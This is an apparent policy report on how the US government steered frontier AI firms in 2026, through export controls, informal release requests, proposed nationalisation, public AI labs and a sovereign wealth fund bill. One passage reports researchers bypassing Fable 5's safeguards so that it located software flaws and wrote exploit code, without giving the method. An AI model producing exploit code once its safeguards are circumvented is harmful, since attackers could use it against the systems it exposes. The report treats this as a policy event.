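The order is also less of a barrier to compulsory licensing than officials have suggested. A White House official told Axios that it bars any mandatory federal licensing of AI models. But the order states that nothing in "this section" authorises a licensing requirement, and a later clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers on 12 June.

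### How did one letter take Fable 5 off the market?

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5, the successor to Claude Mythos Preview, had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing.

In a letter Anthropic received on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not require the company to close the models to Americans, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

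Lutnick gave no specific reason. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration. These included Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, whose models Lutnick could not withdraw.

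Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but researchers with access to those models could check its claim. If the claim was right, the shutdown removed very little danger, while defenders lost a useful tool.

The government restored access in stages:

1. On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own staff.
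2. On 30 June, he withdrew the requirement for both models. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his letter as saying a licence was "no longer required".
3. On 1 July, Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to the public. It was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 with the government.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models, computing capacity for tests and faster warnings about misuse. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter of 26 June noted a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Some of these commitments extended earlier cooperation, but officials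 had gained a larger role in future releases without any new law.

### Was the letter legal?

Lutnick cited two powers, both described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The Commerce Department's export regulations let officials require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick applied these powers to every foreign person, including citizens of allied countries, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

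Using a model may also not count as exporting it. A user in Toronto who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, not the weights. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no underlying technology or source code is transferred. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked this power.

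The department's best argument that access to a model is an export is probably that a rival could distill the model by training its own on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the form that computers run, is not an export, even though an engineer can laboriously work backwards from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model an export.

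Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement a week later.

### Why did OpenAI delay GPT-5.6?

The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to limit its next model to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI never received a compulsory order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls the request the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

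OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. It planned to start with 20 partners, and Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the company said it considered cooperation the quickest route to a wide release but did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default". The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions.

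A source told Axios on 7 July that the administration had approved the release, and OpenAI made the model public on 9 July. A White House official denied any approval, saying "no such permission is required or granted". The official was right about the law, but OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose two products to an unexpected order, so it had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

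| | Executive order | Letter to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted | President Trump | Commerce Secretary Lutnick | Two White House offices |
| Dates (2026) | Signed 2 June; scheme due about 1 August | In force 12 to 30 June | Limited preview 26 June to 9 July |
| Legal force on developers | None; participation is voluntary | Compulsory, with criminal and civil penalties | None |
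| Models | Those the National Security Agency designates | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
| Result | A voluntary review of up to 30 days | Anthropic disabled both models for everyone | OpenAI postponed the public release by about two weeks |

### What have the new task forces announced?

The White House's Super Intelligence Force, one of two similarly named bodies that appeared in the autumn, coordinates policy and deals with AI companies for the government. Jay Clayton leads it, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Clayton shares the leadership with three other officials, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*. One of them is Emil Michael, who also wrote the case against Anthropic.

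By early December the Force had announced little beyond the timetable for the audits and board committees that the companies accepted in the White House Accord. It is preparing its February report and reviewing how companies report hacks and other incidents, and how the government could respond better under existing law, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

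The Justice Department announced its Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says its duties include organising the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommending priorities, and writing guidance on when to prosecute. The task force can ask prosecutors to notify it before they open an AI investigation or seek charges, and it is the department's main contact with the White House Force. This should reduce duplication, but it also puts the officials who bargain with AI companies in direct contact with those who coordinate prosecutions, so a company might worry that resisting a request could affect a criminal case.

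The announcement covered structure and duties, not new rules for AI developers.

### Which tools can the government use?

| Tool | What it can compel | Who reviews it | How fast it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Acceptance of the government's terms by companies that want its contracts; removal of a supplier from defence work | Federal courts; Congress must receive notice of some exclusions | Days to impose; six to seven months to a full ruling in Anthropic's case |
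| Export controls | A licence before foreigners receive a product | Courts, on narrow grounds; congressional committees, by asking questions | The same day |
| Defense Production Act | Priority for the government's orders; some information from companies | Courts, usually with deference to the president | Days or weeks |
| Security clearances | Compliance with security rules as the price of classified work | Mainly the agency that grants them | 18 months to grant in Anthropic's case; potentially days to suspend |
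| Compute and energy permits | Conditions on new data centres, or delay | Courts, as well as state and local authorities | Months or years |
| Informal requests | Nothing | Nobody | About a day |

The fastest tools in this table get the least court review. The Export Control Reform Act exempts licensing decisions from the law under which courts ordinarily review federal agencies, so a company challenging one has to argue that officials exceeded their authority or violated the Constitution.

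Most of the tools are also much better at stopping a company than at making it do something. The government could take Claude out of the Pentagon, but it could not make Anthropic accept the use of Claude in autonomous weapons. The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, comes closest to compulsion because it lets the president put military orders ahead of a company's other customers. It clearly suits a shortage of something the company already makes, but it is far less clear that the president could use it to make Anthropic retrain Claude or abandon its terms. Hegseth's threat to do so treated Anthropic as an essential supplier, while he also claimed it was a security risk, depending on which gave him more leverage.

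A security clearance matters only to companies that want classified work. Permits affect future capacity but not models already running in data centres. State and local authorities decide many permits, so it is easier for the federal government to help a cooperative company, by offering federal land or a faster decision, than to block an uncooperative one from expanding.

None of these tools gives the US government much control over foreign developers or weights that anyone can already download. Soft nationalisation works best on large American companies with closed models, because they have government contracts, American staff and an online service they can switch off.

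### Do improvised orders escape accountability?

The summer's events largely support critics who say improvised orders give the state control without accountability. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the order to Anthropic and that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026). Members of Congress were still relying on public accounts when they wrote to the department six days after the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). OpenAI's position was even stranger, because the White House denied having made any decision that the company could appeal.

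Outsiders also could not tell whether officials had treated the two companies consistently, because the government had published no standard to check against. Anthropic, which was suing the government at the time, received an order with criminal penalties, while OpenAI received a request. The difference may have an innocent explanation, since Fable 5 was already on sale and GPT-5.6 was not.

Defenders of such orders reply that emergencies require discretion. If criminals had found a way to turn Fable 5 into a reliable hacking tool, a hearing lasting weeks would have been too slow. Officials might also have had secret intelligence, and a public explanation could have taught others the technique. Even Anthropic, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), supported a government power to block unsafe releases, provided that the law set out a transparent and fair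 process.

This reply justifies acting quickly on the first day, but it doesn't justify withholding a detailed explanation from the company or avoiding review afterwards. It also does little to excuse how the government treated Anthropic in March. Hegseth claimed an urgent national security interest, yet his department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. Lin found no urgency that could justify denying Anthropic a hearing first, although the D.C. Circuit rejected a similar complaint in the case before it.

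Congress could let officials act quickly but limit their discretion by making emergency orders temporary. Federal restraining orders issued without hearing the other side already work this way, normally expiring after 14 days unless a judge extends them. Under the same rule, Lutnick could still have sent his letter on 12 June, but by 26 June he would have had to give a judge his evidence, in secret if necessary, or let the order lapse. That might have brought Fable 5 back only four days earlier, but it would have required someone outside the administration to examine the reason for the shutdown. The rule would also have to cover requests like the one to OpenAI, or future administrations would make requests instead of issuing orders. It might require officials to put such requests in writing and notify Congress.

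## Should the state build or take over advanced AI?

The American government steered AI companies in 2026 without owning them. Some people think the state should own advanced AI outright, and they have three different designs in mind:

- A government could take over existing companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. This is nationalisation, the transfer of a private company or its assets to state ownership.
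- It could gather the leading researchers and computers into a single national project, and stop anyone else from competing with it.
- It could pay for a publicly built model that people could use instead of private ones, and leave the companies alone.

A takeover or a national project would give the state control over nearly everything, including release timing, permitted uses and profits. A publicly built model would give it no control over private companies. A good argument for one design may therefore not support another.

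### Why would a state take over AI companies?

Taimur Baig, chief economist of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, a former International Monetary Fund economist, argued in May 2026 for nationalising parts of the AI industry. The DBS podcast episode *Kopi Time E178*, in which they answer their critics, lists their arguments as public safety, strategic importance, distributional fairness and "common imperative".

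In *Who should own AI?*, Khanna (2026) sets out the case for state ownership before arguing against it. On this view, nuclear technology can provide clean power or destroy a city, so states control it and have treaties to limit its spread. Advanced AI could also do great good, but it could help someone disrupt a power grid or design a pathogen. A few firms are building systems on which whole economies may soon run, and their wealth can turn into political power. The public also paid for decades of the underlying research and produced the data used to train the models.

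The last argument supports giving the public a share of the profits, which a tax or a shareholding could do without a takeover. The nuclear comparison is a better argument, and Ackerman (2026) makes it more bluntly in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction. But the comparison supports state control more than state ownership. Private companies own most American nuclear power stations, and a federal regulator licenses them and can shut them down. Someone who finds the comparison convincing could just as well support Amodei's aviation-style regulator.

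Schneier and Sanders would have the US government take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors decide the companies will never earn enough, because the public would still want their products. Each company would become two organisations. A public agency similar to the national laboratories, overseen by Congress, would do the research and build the products. The data centres would operate like electricity or water utilities, with local or regional owners and strict rules on what they charge.

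Executives and investors would get no generous payout, and researchers would earn roughly civil service pay. In return, Schneier and Sanders expect models that carry no advertising, are trained only on properly licensed data and respond to the public's demands. Cooperating laboratories could also avoid duplicating one another's expensive training runs.

Anthropic's share offering in November was the largest on record, so investors have not lost faith so far. If the companies did fail, the value of a state takeover would depend on why. A company that had built too many data centres might go bankrupt while its models were still excellent, and the state could then buy them cheaply. But Schneier and Sanders think free open-weight models may undercut the companies, in which case the state would be paying for something people could already download. One reader of the essay objected that if the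 companies fail, someone will buy their assets anyway. Someone probably would, but the buyer could be Google or Microsoft, which would leave even fewer companies in control of the technology.

Some company leaders have also discussed nationalisation. Around the start of March 2026, Sam Altman wrote that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. He added that this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory, and that he wanted a close partnership between governments and the companies. OpenAI had just agreed to supply the Department of War and stood to gain from such a partnership, so his remark is weak evidence that he would accept a takeover. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, is quoted in Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.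 He warns that an industry that takes white-collar jobs and refuses to help the military will bring nationalisation on itself.

### What could go wrong with a takeover?

Khanna's main objection is that software spreads in a way uranium does not. A state can fence off a reactor, and inspectors can check whether anyone has diverted uranium to weapons. But thousands of researchers in many countries already know how to build AI, and anyone can download a capable Chinese model.

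Khanna is right about older models, but less so about the newest ones. The weights of a closed frontier model sit in a few guarded data centres, and training its successor takes chips that only a few companies can make. He concedes that the nuclear comparison fits these top models better. Even so, a state that owned the leading American AI companies would have exclusive control only over the capabilities that put them a few months ahead of Chinese developers.

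A takeover could also shorten that lead. Khanna expects state laboratories to be safer but slower and less capable, because bureaucracies prefer caution to the hit-and-miss experiments that produce breakthroughs. Staff might also leave. Congress can take a company's weights, chips and buildings, but the Thirteenth Amendment bars it from forcing people to work. Much of a laboratory's knowledge is tacit, meaning that its researchers learned it from experience and never wrote it down. jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* links this tacit knowledge to the fragility of the frontier.

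Employees would be more likely to leave if they were on civil service pay, especially those whose shares have already made them rich. Others would object on principle. Slashdot reports that 100 people at OpenAI and 856 at Google signed a letter during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. They urged their bosses to refuse to let the companies' models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight.

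China's behaviour is some evidence that this worry is reasonable. The Chinese government has far more power over companies than the American government does, but it mostly steers its AI laboratories through procurement, data rules and access to computing. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a blunt takeover could damage the incentives that made these laboratories useful, and that a laboratory could fall behind if it lost its best researchers.

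A takeover would also concentrate power in the executive branch, which would make it easier for a leader to seize power with AI. Anthropic could refuse when the Department of War demanded to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but the director of a state laboratory who refused the same demand could lose their job that day. Schneier and Sanders rely on Congress to oversee the laboratories, but several readers of their essay did not trust the current administration to run them. An independent commission would be safer than a government department, although since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal by the president.

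### What would American law require?

A president cannot simply order a takeover. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman told his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running, hours before a national steelworkers' strike was due to start. The secretary asked the companies' presidents to keep managing the mills for the government. They obeyed under protest, and the companies sued. Eight weeks later, the US Supreme Court ruled for the companies, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

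The Court held that a president's power to seize property must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute authorised this seizure, and in 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to allow such seizures in emergencies. Truman also could not rely on his role as commander in chief, because keeping factories open at home was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities". Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion that a president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress.

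At the time, the Defense Production Act had its own procedure for taking property, which the government called too cumbersome for the crisis. Congress let that part lapse in 1953. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, finds that the rest of the act gives no clear basis even for taking shares in a company. The Trump administration has taken stakes in several companies, but Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* notes that those companies formally consented, unlike the steel mills.

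The Court expressly said that Congress could authorise a takeover. The Fifth Amendment would then require the government to pay "just compensation", which normally means the market value at the time. Before Anthropic's listing, investors expected it to be valued at $1.5 trillion. At that price, Anthropic alone would have cost seven and a half times the $200 billion research portfolio that Schneier and Sanders say Congress manages. The government would get a valuable company for its money, but it would also have to decide what to do about the roughly $800 billion of computing that Anthropic has promised to buy. Waiting until the companies fail, as Schneier and Sanders suggest, would make the purchase far cheaper.

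Buying shares on the open market would not give the government control of Anthropic, because the founders' special share has a majority of the votes on most matters. Congress would have to take that share too, or take the company's assets directly. Assets are harder to value than shares, and Lawfare says the law is unclear on whether intellectual property counts as "private property" under the Fifth Amendment. Patents may not count, but the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can, and a closed model's weights are more like a trade secret than a patent.

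### Why did a state monopoly work for atomic energy?

The closest American precedent is the US Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946). It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission of five members. The president appointed them with the Senate's consent and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The act had these main provisions:

- The Commission owned all fissionable material, meaning mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, and compensated any previous owners.
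- It also owned every plant that could make enough of this material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Smaller research facilities could stay private.
- Private contractors could run the Commission's plants, under frequent inspection.
- Anyone who revealed atomic secrets in order to harm the United States could face life imprisonment or death.
- Congress had 90 days to consider a report on the social, economic and international effects of each civilian use before the Commission could license it.

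The monopoly was workable mainly because the government already owned almost everything. The Manhattan Project, the army's wartime programme to build the bomb, had paid for the plants and laboratories, and the act transferred them to the Commission. Congress did not have to buy out large companies or interrupt a service that millions of people used. The Commission also kept much of the expertise, because companies such as General Electric and Union Carbide ran plants for it and the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory.

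| | Atomic energy in 1946 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main owner before a takeover | The US government | Private companies and their shareholders |
| What the state must guard | Scarce materials and enormous plants | Chips, weights that a thief could copy, and know-how |
| Users | The military, researchers and some hospitals | Businesses and individuals around the world |
| Foreign rivals | None with a bomb | Chinese developers a few months behind |
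| Other employers for the experts | Mostly universities | Rival companies at home and abroad |

Even in these favourable conditions, the monopoly did not last. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. Congress let private companies own reactors from 1954, and in 1964 it ended the government's automatic ownership of nuclear material.

The Commission also had to both promote and regulate nuclear power. In the 1960s a growing number of critics complained that its radiation rules were too weak, and in 1975 two new agencies took over its work, one of them purely a regulator. A state AI laboratory would create the same conflict of interest. The government would be judging the safety of its own product, so the country would still need an independent regulator.

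France is a better precedent for taking over private companies that already have customers. Hajdari recounts in *Public ownership of AI?* that France nationalised gas, electricity, coal and its four largest commercial banks between 1944 and 1946. Roughly 200 companies had generated the country's electricity and 1,150 had distributed it. In Lyon, two competitors supplied different types of current. A single national company could remove this duplication.

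The utility half of Schneier and Sanders's plan might bring similar savings if AI companies are building more data centres than they need. But a household in Lyon could buy electricity only from a company with cables there, whereas an AI user can switch to a service in another country within minutes.

### What became of the Manhattan Project for AI?

The best-known prediction of a single national project comes from *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expected officials to be asking by 2026 or 2027 whether the United States needed a Manhattan Project for AGI, and some form of government project to follow by 2027 or 2028. He thought the companies would join more or less willingly, much as aircraft manufacturers work for the Pentagon, so the state would not have to seize them. He also expected their core researchers to move to a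 secure site.

A national project appeals to people who fear a race between companies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that a successful project would probably have to absorb friendly AI projects and prevent unauthorised ones. To get companies to join, the state could offer money, help with security, extra computing and less bureaucracy, and could also use legal requirements. But merging the American teams would not end the race with China, and could make it worse, since the Chinese government would have good reason to see a secret American state programme as a military threat.

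Events have only partly followed Aschenbrenner's prediction. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI, but Congress did not create one. Two months later, at the White House, President Trump announced Stargate, a data centre project funded by private companies. In November 2025 he launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared in his order to the Manhattan Project. The mission links the national laboratories' supercomputers and data for scientific research, with AI companies as partners.

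By December 2026 no national project existed, but officials and legislators were discussing one, much as Aschenbrenner expected. The Cairo Review cites a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn that mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence. Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalisation has already begun gradually, through government subsidies, ownership stakes, export controls and purchases.

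The Cairo Review describes four events that could push the American government further toward a takeover. A model might cross a widely recognised threshold of danger, or officials might learn too late of a jump in ability. The armed forces might come to depend on frontier models, or China might make a breakthrough. The first of these has partly happened with Claude Mythos Preview, and it led to more supervision, not a takeover. Aschenbrenner's dates of 2027 and 2028 are still ahead.

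### What can a public laboratory build?

Many supporters of public AI want something less drastic than a takeover. The World Economic Forum's *Public AI infrastructure* (2025) describes public AI as publicly owned and controlled infrastructure that serves society's goals instead of profit. Public Knowledge's *2024 Public AI White Paper* (2024) adds that everyone should have affordable access to it. According to Schneier and Sanders, Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories.

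The Swiss model, Apertus, is one of the most complete examples. Two public universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, released it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. Its two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (weights), were trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in more than 1,000 languages. About 40% of this material was not in English.

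As a rule of thumb, training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25. The main training run used about 6 million chip-hours on Alps, a public supercomputer. A company renting the same chips at $2 to $3 an hour would have paid $12 million to $18 million, not including staff and earlier experiments.

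Apertus is far more open than most open-weight models. The Swiss team published the training data and code as well as the weights, under a licence that permits commercial use. Anyone can therefore check what Apertus was trained on, which is impossible with GPT or Claude. The team also excluded websites whose owners had asked AI developers not to crawl them, even when it had copies from before the request.

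On tests of general knowledge and common sense, the larger version of Apertus was roughly level with a Meta model of the same size, released in July 2024 and also free to download. It was weaker at mathematics and programming than the best open-weight models. OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month before Apertus, was far ahead.

Singapore got a public model more cheaply by adapting an existing one. In 2025 its national AI programme further trained Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on South-East Asian languages. A small country can get a stronger model for its money this way, but it has to accept the data and methods the original developer used.

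### Could Europe afford a frontier model?

The European Union has set up "AI factories" around its public supercomputers, where researchers and start-ups can get computing time. It also plans up to five much larger "gigafactories", for which it announced €20 billion in February 2025. Private investors are expected to pay much of the total cost. Hajdari reports that in 2026 the European Commission proposed to triple the continent's data centre capacity within seven years. The same proposal would keep Amazon, Microsoft and Google out of the most sensitive government contracts.

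| Computer or user | Approximate number of chips | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,750 | Running; the Apertus team used up to 4,096 at once |
| JUPITER, Germany | 24,000 | Running since 2025 |
| Each EU gigafactory | 100,000 | Planned |
| Anthropic | Equivalent of 1.2 million H100s | In use at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate |
| OpenAI | Equivalent of 1.7 million H100s | In use at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate |

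Alps and JUPITER use close relatives of the H100, so JUPITER has about 1.4% of the computing that OpenAI was using. The gigafactories would have newer chips. If each chip did the work of three H100s, the five sites together would match about 1.5 million H100s, close to OpenAI's total at the end of 2025. But many companies and universities would share the sites, and OpenAI will have far more computing by the time they open. Europe could probably train one very good model if it gave that model priority over everything else, but it would struggle to keep up year after year.

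Some Europeans want to pool money and staff in a "CERN for AI". CERN is the physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve countries founded in 1954 to build particle accelerators none of them could easily afford alone. The International Center for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, estimated that an AI version would need €30–35 billion in its first three years. The European Commission has started with a much smaller pilot programme called RAISE, which had about €107 million at its launch in November 2025.

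CERN's founding treaty rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. Those rules would suit an AI laboratory that studied how models work or built medical tools, but they would be dangerous for a frontier laboratory, which could be obliged to share a new model even after finding that it was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. CERN also has no commercial competitors, so it can keep its physicists without matching the pay at OpenAI.

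### Does a public model have to be at the frontier?

In *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024), Lockwood doubts that a government could keep up with the frontier of AI. He was responding to a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator report, which proposed that the US government own computing, data and models, and regulate private AI companies like utilities. Lockwood works in AI infrastructure and was previously a contractor in government supercomputing.

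Lockwood's main concern is hiring. A government would have to pay leading researchers more than it pays the president, and many would still dislike working in a slow organisation that decides by consensus. He also asks what would happen to a public data centre when Congress fails to pass a budget. This worry is realistic, since the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons sent about 1,400 employees home during the shutdown of October 2025. Lockwood thinks copying the leading companies' work would be too expensive even for a government. He wants the state to work with industry instead, as its national laboratories already do.

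He also wrote that he would love to see a government laboratory with one of the ten largest supercomputers train a trillion-parameter model to completion. The Swiss team finished training Apertus on Alps, one of the world's ten fastest supercomputers in 2025, but the model was one-fourteenth of that size.

The Vanderbilt report, in passages that Lockwood quotes, answers such doubts by presenting public AI as a complement to private AI. Public engineers would work on problems that bring in little money, such as improving veterans' benefits, and would help agencies judge what contractors offer them. Lockwood replies that these are applications of AI, and that most of the expense is in building the computers and models they run on. His objection holds wherever a suitable private or open-weight model already exists, but agencies still need some experts of their own to choose and test one.

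How good a public model has to be depends on its purpose. Schneier on Security's *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* compares a public model to a public option in health care, which private companies would have to match on price, quality and ethics. That pressure exists only where customers could switch to the public model. A translation agency might use a year-old public model, but a software company that relies on agents for a day's programming could not. Free Chinese models already push prices down, so a public model could contribute more by showing that developers can respect website owners' wishes and still build something useful.

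To be independent of foreign companies, a country needs a reliable model but not necessarily the best one. Schneier on Security's *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (2026) argues that an American company's data centre in Canada would still be subject to American law. In June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department cut off foreign customers' access to Fable 5. A hospital that used a public model to summarise patient notes would have been unaffected. The same would be true of a hospital using any open-weight model on computers that its own government controlled, so for this purpose public computers matter more than a model trained from scratch.

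Researchers also benefit from a model well behind the frontier. With Apertus, they can trace how particular training data affects a model's behavior, which requires data that private developers keep secret. They can't use it to study the most dangerous abilities, because those appear first in the strongest models. Government testers therefore still need access to the strongest private models.

A public frontier model would be much harder to keep open than Apertus, which can be fully public partly because it gives attackers nothing they could not already download. Schneier and Sanders want the most important models to be open and transparent, but publishing the weights of Mythos Preview would have taken away defenders' head start. A public frontier model also would not stop a private company from releasing a dangerous one. A government worried about OpenAI's next model would get more protection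 from a regulator with the staff to test that model and the power to delay it.

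## Should the public own a share of the AI companies?

A government can own shares in an AI company without running it or building a rival. Shares can give the public money, through dividends or a rising share price, and influence, through votes and board seats. An owner can have one without the other, as Amazon does with its non-voting stake in Anthropic. Most plans for public ownership are mainly about money, but Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants the public to have both money and influence.

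### What would Sanders's bill do?

Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. He argues that companies trained their models on the books, code, art and conversations of millions of people, so the public should share the proceeds. The bill would impose a tax that companies pay in stock:

1. A company would owe the tax if it took in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and related equipment, AI models or advanced robots. A model counts if its training took at least 10^25 operations, a figure the Treasury would adjust every year as training became more efficient.
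2. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business. Google could not keep its models and its advertising in one group.
3. The company would issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held half of every class.
4. Whenever the company issued more shares, to investors or to its own staff, it would issue the same number to the Treasury.

American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, a critique from a centre-right think tank, gives the example of a company with 100 shares that would create another 100 and hand them over. No cash would leave the company, but someone who owned 10% of it would then own 5%.

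The shares would go into a fund run by a commission of seven people. The president would choose them from lists drawn up by the leaders of the House and Senate, with no more than four from one party. Members could not hold a stake in an AI company, or work for one until five years after leaving the commission. The commission would cast all the fund's votes and appoint as many directors as those votes allowed. The directors would pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the other shareholders' expense, and nobody could sue them for doing so.

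With exactly half of the votes, the commission could block anything that needs a majority of shareholders, such as a merger, but it could not pass anything alone. Shareholders don't vote on whether to release a model. On an evenly split board, a motion to delay a release would fail, and the managers could go ahead unless the company's rules required the board's approval first. Taken literally, the bill would also give the Treasury half of the special class of stock that Anthropic's trust uses to elect directors, which could weaken an existing safeguard.

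Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A fund that owned half of every leading company seems able to slow them all at once, which would remove the competitive disadvantage of being the only cautious one. But the bill forbids the commission from using its votes in a way that coordinates the "competitive conduct" of rival companies. A joint delay of new products might well break that rule, so the bill would need a safety exception.

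The fund would make 5% of its average value available each year, and Congress would decide how to divide that money between cash payments and services such as health care and housing. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. In August, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 listed one sponsor and no action beyond referral to the Senate Finance Committee. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. The Democrats who then take over could pass a tax with a simple majority through the Senate's budget procedure, but President Trump could veto it.

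### What have the companies and the president offered?

OpenAI proposed a milder plan in April 2026 in its policy paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*. A Public Wealth Fund would give every citizen, including people who own no investments, a stake in growth driven by AI. The Decoder reports that the fund would buy long-term assets in AI companies and the wider economy. OpenAI left companies and policymakers to work out where the starting money would come from. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* supports the idea, arguing that as machines do more of the work, income will move from wages to whoever owns the machines.

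In July, the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman had suggested each leading AI company give 5% of its shares to a federal fund, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Hajdari recounts that Altman had met Sanders in June and told him that he supported the principle but not a 50% stake.

Trump likes the idea too. In June he spoke of making Americans "partners in this revolution", and said that on economics he and Sanders "aren't that far apart". *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that his former AI adviser David Sacks had warned hours earlier that nationalisation would speed up a fusion of companies and government. By October Trump had said only "I might" when asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI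 and Anthropic* adds that, as of July, Anthropic had reportedly held no talks with the administration about a stake.

The Trump administration has already bought stakes in companies. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counted 43 federal deals for shares, or for rights to buy them later, by October 2026. The largest investment in a chip company was 9.9% of Intel, which the government bought for $8.9 billion in August 2025. The stake's value rose to as much as $61 billion, then fell to about $41 billion within weeks. Trump also ordered officials in February 2025 to plan a national wealth fund, but none exists, and only Congress can create one, according to Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, quoted in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*.

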